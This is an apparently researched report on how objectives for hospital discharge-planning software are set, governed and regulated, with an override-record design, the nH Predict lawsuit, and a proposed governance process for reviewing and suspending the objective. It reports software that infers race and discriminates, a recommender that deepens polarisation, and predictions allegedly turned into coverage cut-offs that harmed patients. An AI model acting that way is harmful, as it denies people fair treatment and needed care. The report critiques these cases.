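One reason to train a planner on overrides is the amount of data available. Singh and colleagues estimate that 50 clinicians managing chronic disease could respond to at least 500,000 recommendations in six months, far more than any hospital could collect through interviews. Recommendations that clinicians change are especially informative because they show what the clinician preferred and how far the advice was from it. Overrides can also reveal a goal that the designers forgot.

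But a planner that learns from clinicians also learns their mistakes. If the most experienced clinicians share a bad habit, giving them extra weight strengthens it. Singh and colleagues warn that the same could happen with biased decisions about patients from minority groups, and their framework does not yet guard against this.

Payment incentives can enter the objective in a similar way. In the framework, a treatment's value depends on the organisation's payment contract, so the same treatment for the same patient can score differently under different contracts. Singh and colleagues defend this by arguing that contracts paying for good outcomes encourage early, effective treatment and are necessary for learning an objective that serves patients. Their defence depends heavily on which outcomes the contract rewards. If a hospital discourages discharges home to avoid readmission penalties,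 the planner will learn from its clinicians' choices to favour nursing facilities, and that preference will look like clinical expertise.

Clinicians' deference also distorts the evidence. If they accept a plan because the planner recommended it, training on those acceptances reinforces the planner's existing objective.

Mistakes can also become harder to detect over time. Singh and colleagues describe an organisation whose clinicians have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override advice to refer, so the system gives it less often. Patients who need a cardiologist then get worse, but the override rate falls because clinicians cannot override advice they never see, and the fall looks like success. To detect the mistake, a hospital has to keep testing recommendations that the system has stopped making.

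Some goals never appear in the data because nobody mentions them. One case in the 2026 sepsis experiment involved a man with advanced pancreatic cancer who had refused resuscitation but wanted aggressive treatment so that he could go home to his family. Survival was not his only concern, yet only three of the 158 physicians who left comments asked for the system to consider other goals. Most of the rest may have agreed that other goals mattered but not thought to write it down.

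Overrides are therefore a good way to find cases that need attention, but a poor basis for setting the weights in an objective automatically.

### A short override record

To use overrides as evidence, a hospital has to ask for reasons in a form that clinicians will complete. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals where doctors had to pick a reason from a menu. In 37.7% of cases they picked "no overridden reason selected", and in 43.3% they picked "physician approved override", which does not explain why. Doctors typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those comments were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

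The menu was part of the problem, since most of its options named who had approved the override rather than what was wrong with the alert. The notes that Kaiser's case managers wrote when they closed referrals were more useful because they named a fact, such as an existing order for home health care. For a discharge planner, four questions would probably be enough:

1. Which plan did you choose instead?
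2. What was the main problem with the recommended plan?
   - **Prediction:** its estimates are wrong for this patient.
   - **Feasibility:** we cannot carry it out.
   - **Aim:** the estimates may be right and the plan is possible, but another plan better serves what matters here.
3. What did the planner miss? (A few words.)
4. If the problem is the aim, whose aim is it: the patient's, the family's, the clinician's or the hospital's?

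Most clinicians would need only two clicks and a short phrase. In an invented example, a planner that minimises readmission makes 400 recommendations in a month. Clinicians accept 300 and override 100, with these results.

| Main problem | Overrides | Typical entry | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 34 | "Daughter is a nurse, now lives with her" | Compare the predictions with what happens |
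| Feasibility | 38 | "No facility bed until Monday" | Update the list of available plans |
| Aim | 18 | "Wants her own bed, accepts the risk" | Refer to the people responsible for the objective |
| No usable answer | 10 | "ok" | Read the chart |

The 38 feasibility entries are not evidence against the objective. If 25 of them record that no bed was free, the planner needs current information about beds.

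The prediction entries take longer to judge. Suppose 30 of these 34 patients went home, with an average predicted readmission risk of 24%. At that risk, about seven of them would return within 30 days, but only three do. If the predictions were right, a result this low would still happen about one time in 20, so the hospital should collect more months of data before concluding that the clinicians judged the risk more accurately. It can start recording who lives with each patient straight away.

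Suppose that 12 of the 18 aim entries report the patient's own wish, two the family's and four the clinician's. The 12 are the clearest evidence of an objective mismatch. For the other six, someone should ask the patient what she wants, if she is able to answer. A team that treated every override as a dispute about goals would estimate that such disputes affect 25% of recommendations, but the entries support only 4.5%.

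The true rate could still be much higher, because the record covers only overrides. To check, a nurse takes a random sample of 30 of the 300 patients whose clinicians accepted the advice, shows them the estimates for both plans, and asks which they would choose. Six (20%) prefer the plan that the planner did not recommend, which suggests that about 60 of the 300 would (95% confidence interval roughly 23 to 116). Even the lower limit is above 18, so most of the patients whose wishes differed from the planner's advice were probably among those whose clinicians accepted it.

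## Deciding who may set and change the objective

Suppose a hospital discovers, as the invented one did, that a fifth of the patients whose clinicians accepted the planner's advice would have preferred the other plan. It must then decide whether to change the objective, and often nobody knows who may do that. The software company wrote the formula, a committee approved it years ago, and the doctor who hears the complaints can change only one patient's plan at a time. A hospital should decide who may change the objective before it starts using a planner, because every objective will eventually need changing.

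### Why every written objective has gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a machine's objective with a contract. A complete contract would specify what each party owes in every possible situation, and almost nobody can write one. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 states no exceptions, but the parties don't expect the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

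Such gaps arise in discharge-planning software for the same reasons. Its designers cannot foresee every situation, such as a patient whose husband is dying at home. Working out a rule for each rare case takes more work than it seems worth. They may agree that loneliness matters but have no measure of it that the software can use. They may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more in a year.

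People fill the gaps in a contract with law, custom and common sense, so a seller knows that rotten peas are unacceptable even if the contract doesn't say so. A planner can't fill gaps this way because it has only its formula. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified objectives are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable.

The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because a seller has her own interests and may exploit a gap in the contract, while a machine starts with only the goal its designers give it. The remedies still carry over. Parties to a contract often plan to renegotiate once they know more, or leave disputes about missing terms to a court. Similarly, a hospital can set review dates in advance and name someone to decide cases the objective doesn't cover. That person will have much control over what the planner does, so it matters whose interests they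 represent.

### The operator's goals and the patient's

In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned if it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organisation running it. They call it socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects.

One of their examples is a hiring tool whose designer wants to avoid racial bias and leaves race out of the data. The tool infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway, which is a failure of direct alignment. In another, a social network's recommendations keep users engaged, as the company wants, but also increase political polarisation, and the company knowingly continues. Better engineering could help the designer of the hiring tool, but it would not help the public in the second case, because the company will change course only when it faces a law, a social norm or a loss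 of business.

For the 82-year-old woman with heart failure, a hospital trying to avoid readmission penalties might use a planner that recommends the nursing facility, while an insurer that pays for all her care might use one that recommends home. Both planners could work as intended without either operator learning what she wants.

Her wishes don't settle what is best for society either. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for each nursing facility stay in 2023. An insurer that cuts unnecessary days saves money that could pay for someone else's care, but cutting necessary days moves the cost to the patient and her family. Much of the argument over the best-known case in this field is about whether the days an insurer cut were necessary.

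### The nH Predict case

UnitedHealthcare, the insurance arm of UnitedHealth Group, is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans. In July 2019 it began using naviHealth to manage members' care after they left the hospital, and UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in May 2020. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists what the software estimates: how much function the patient will regain, how much help she will need at discharge, her chance of readmission, how much therapy she will get, where similar patients went next, and how long she will stay in a skilled nursing facility.

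An estimated length of stay is based on how long earlier patients stayed. Some may have left early because their coverage ended, and others may have stayed late because nobody had arranged care at home, so the estimate doesn't show how long a new patient needs to stay. It is still useful for planning. A nurse who expects a patient to leave in about 17 days can order a walking frame in time, and an error of a few days does little harm. But if an insurer stops paying on day 17 because the software predicted 17 days, the same error could leave a patient without care she needs.

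A lawsuit filed in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used the estimates in this second way. According to a summary of the complaint by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the plaintiffs say that nH Predict replaced physicians in coverage decisions, whatever the patient's own doctor recommended. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

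The news outlet STAT reported that managers had told clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the projected days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 17-day projection, 1% is about four hours, so the target makes more sense as an average across many patients. Even then, a coordinator who let one patient stay an extra week would have to cut most of a week from other patients' stays. If the reports are right, the managers turned a prediction into an objective without changing the software.

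UnitedHealth Group denies that it uses nH Predict to refuse care. It told the court that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. It said that only physicians may deny coverage, that naviHealth employs about 122 of them, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the software. In the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a company spokesperson called the tool a guide for families and caregivers and said the suit had no merit.

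The company does say that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies, although the coordinators make the final decision on the date. The timing could affect coverage even if physicians make every denial independently. A patient who could lose coverage at a review on day 17 would probably keep it for another week if the review were on day 24.

### Where the lawsuit stands

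No court has decided whether the main allegation is true. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say it broke that promise. Either side could therefore win without the court deciding whether anyone needed a longer stay or whether the company's objective served patients badly.

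The case may still reveal the objective. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents about nH Predict's development goals, its expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce its projected savings on care after a hospital stay and records from its internal AI review board, but not the source code or data. The order expressly leaves open whether the company used nH Predict to decide coverage.

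In May 2026, magistrate judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Both dates may have been pushed back since, because on 1 September Elkins allowed the company to amend its defence, gave the plaintiffs' experts until 14 October and told both sides to propose other extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

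The nH Predict complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that would be two appeals and roughly two reversals. News stories often report the 90% as nH Predict's error rate, but nobody knows how many of the other 998 denials were wrong, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

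### The Senate investigation and later figures

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It deals mainly with prior authorisation, in which a patient's doctors must get the insurer's approval before care begins. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for care in nursing, rehabilitation and long-term hospital facilities in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, its denial rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. Its rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%.

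These figures do not establish that nH Predict caused the rise. They cover requests to enter a facility, while the lawsuit is about when payment stops, and UnitedHealth says its physicians never relied on the tool to deny admission. The report also describes one patient whose projected stay was 16.6 days and whose lawyer says naviHealth ended coverage on day 17. That stay began on 3 June 2019, so the denial came before naviHealth started working for UnitedHealthcare and concerns the software's use for another insurer.

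The insurers' internal documents are better evidence about their objectives. In 2021, UnitedHealthcare considered a model that would approve some requests automatically and send the rest to staff. According to the report, the factors the company weighed included how often it already denied the service, the potential for fraud and waste, and how much money automatic approval would save over human review. None of these three measures what happens to the patient. The denial rate rose in tests. According to the company's minutes, this was because staff found evidence against approval that earlier reviews had missed. CVS, another of the insurers, tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests the company wanted to deny.

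More recent figures come from the federal health department's inspector general, who reviewed 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) reports that the insurers denied 12% of requests for nursing facility care. Patients or providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the ones appealed. So insurers reversed at least 17% of all denials, though some reversals may have followed new information rather than corrected a mistake. According to AHA, naviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors.

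In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that the company's denial rate for nursing facilities had "risen" to 12.9%, which is hardly different from 12.6%. A more telling figure in the letter is that the company reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials. It also denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers, although it says it does not use nH Predict for those hospitals. High denial rates evidently don't require nH Predict, and banning the software would not change an insurer's financial goals.

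If UnitedHealth's account is accurate, physicians made all the denials it later reversed, so a rule that only a physician may deny care would not have prevented them.

### What the law covers

Most current rules concern who makes a decision, how accurate or biased the software is, and what its makers disclose. Few cover the choice of objective.

Medicare's rule for private plans comes closest in the United States. Since January 2024, federal regulations have required Medicare Advantage insurers to apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and to consider each patient's history, condition and doctors' recommendations. A physician or another clinician with suitable expertise must review any denial on medical grounds. In guidance issued that February, CMS said that an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end coverage on that prediction alone. The insurer must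 first reassess the patient and find that she no longer qualifies.

The rule therefore limits which reasons can justify a denial. It does not restrict what an insurer builds its software to predict or what targets managers set for staff. It also does not apply to a hospital's own discharge planner. In April 2025, CMS decided not to adopt a further proposal on artificial intelligence in these plans.

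California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified clinician to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's software must consider the patient's own circumstances and may not rely solely on data about a group. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. These laws govern who makes decisions and what information is used, but they let the insurer choose the software's objective. They also offer little protection to people in Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans.

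The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. Software that advises clinicians can be exempt by statute if, among other conditions, it lets them review the basis for each recommendation so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA asks developers to explain the intended use, inputs, logic and testing. A clinician who reads that explanation may notice that a planner counts only readmissions, but the guidance doesn't specify what a planner should count. Software for administrative work, including predicting future use of care from past claims, falls outside the definition of a device, and many insurers' tools are therefore probably exempt from FDA review.

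Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required developers of certified electronic health record systems to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its output, intended use, funding source, fairness testing and accuracy. A hospital could learn from this that a model predicts cost rather than need, but not which goals the designers left out or how they weighed the rest. In December 2025, the same federal office proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove these requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. Hospitals can protect themselves by writing the disclosures into their purchase contracts.

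The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state in the technical file what the system "is designed to optimise for" and how much its different parameters matter. They must also assess risks to health and fundamental rights and make it possible for a person to override the system. The Act doesn't specify what the objective should be for a discharge decision, and the file is mainly for regulators, so patients may never see it.

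The high-risk category includes much medical-device software, as well as systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for healthcare. The Act originally applied these duties to the public-authority systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Buyers should check which dates now apply.

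### A one-page statement of the objective

A hospital can fill much of this gap itself by writing the objective on one page that a patient could understand. The page for an invented hospital might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Home with visiting nurses, or a skilled nursing facility, for patients over 65 |
| Outcome | Days alive and at home in the 90 days after discharge |
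| Weights | Each readmission counts as 10 lost days, on top of the days in hospital; a patient may choose a different number |
| Limits | No plan that the patient has refused or that nobody will pay for |
| Omitted goals | The family's unpaid work, loneliness, the patient's costs |
| Who gains financially | The hospital, from freed beds and lower readmission penalties; the insurer, when patients go home; the software company, from a fixed fee |
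| Owner | The head of geriatric medicine, who may suspend the planner at any time |
| Next review | In 12 months, or sooner if a trigger occurs |

The page should come with a few worked cases. For the 82-year-old woman, going to a facility lowers the chance of readmission by six percentage points, which counts as 0.6 days in this formula, but it also means 20 fewer days at home. The example shows that the planner will nearly always send patients like her home, and the hospital can then decide whether it intended that.

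The entry on money needs particular care. A software company that earned a share of the savings from shorter hospital stays would have a reason to resist some changes to the objective, and the people approving those changes should know about that arrangement.

### Who may change what

Different people should control different parts of the planner. Discharge staff can update the list of free beds and the coverage rules, since they learn of changes first. The data team can correct and retrain the prediction models. A committee should approve any change to the outcome, weights or limits, including one that arrives in a routine software update. For example, replacing medical need with cost as the predicted outcome would give the planner a new objective, even though it might look like a technical change.

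The committee needs clinicians, a social worker and at least two patients or family carers who have recently been through a discharge. The finance department can explain what each option would cost, but it should not have the deciding vote. Two patients or carers cannot represent everybody, so the statement lets each patient choose her own weight for readmission.

Clinicians need the right to depart from the plan without penalty. A hospital should not set a target for how often they accept the plan or reward them for matching a predicted length of stay. The reported 1% target shows how such a measure could lead staff to set aside their own judgement, whoever formally makes the decision. Clinicians who depart from the plan should still give a reason in the override record.

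The hospital should also track outcomes that are not part of the planner's objective. The invented hospital would telephone a random sample of perhaps 50 patients every three months to ask about bills, loneliness, relatives' lost work and whether they got what they had hoped for. Without those calls, it might not notice these outcomes getting steadily worse while the planner's own results improved.

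Some events should bring the objective back to the committee before the annual review:

1. A law, coverage rule or payment scheme changes which plans are possible or who profits from them.
2. The software company changes the predicted outcome, or the hospital starts using the planner for a new group of patients.
3. Deaths or one of the ignored outcomes worsen by more than an amount set in advance.
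4. Overrides based on the patient's aims exceed 6% of recommendations for two months in a row.
5. Patients or families successfully challenge several plans for the same reason.

The fourth trigger requires two consecutive months because override counts vary by chance. The hypothetical hospital makes 400 recommendations a month and normally records 18 overrides of this kind (4.5%). Even if nothing had changed, it would record at least 24 (6%) in about one month in ten, but would do so in both months of only about one in a hundred consecutive pairs.

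### The case against heavy oversight

Every safeguard takes time that staff could spend with patients. If a doctor spent five minutes checking each of 400 recommendations a month, the work would take about 33 hours. Patients would wait longer in hospital, where they can catch infections and lose strength, and a small hospital might give up a useful planner because it could not supervise it. Hidden objectives would remain without the planner, since clinicians' own choices can reflect habit or pressure to free beds.

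These are good reasons to concentrate the checks on cases where the choice of objective changes the plan. In the earlier example, two objectives led to different plans in 20 of every 1,000 discharges. At that rate, the hospital would have eight such cases among its 400 recommendations, and checking them would take 40 minutes. It would also need to check a small random sample of the others.

A committee can also be slow. If it meets every three months and someone finds a harmful weight the day after a meeting, the planner could make about 1,200 more recommendations before anyone corrects it. The owner can suspend the planner in the meantime, which gives the committee time to replace the weight. Staff planned discharges before they had the software and can do so again for a few weeks.

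The most serious objection is that human review can become a formality. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations. Potter describes a separate lawsuit alleging that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied claims in batches, at about one a second, which would leave them almost no time to review each claim.

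A hospital can test whether its reviewers are paying attention. Each month, staff could add 20 altered recommendations to the review queue, each in clear conflict with the patient's recorded wishes. If reviewers approve any of them, staff could withdraw those before they reach a ward. Reviewers who catch 18 of the 20 are doing useful work. If they catch only five, the hospital should give them fewer cases and more time, and should stop telling patients that a doctor has checked the plan.
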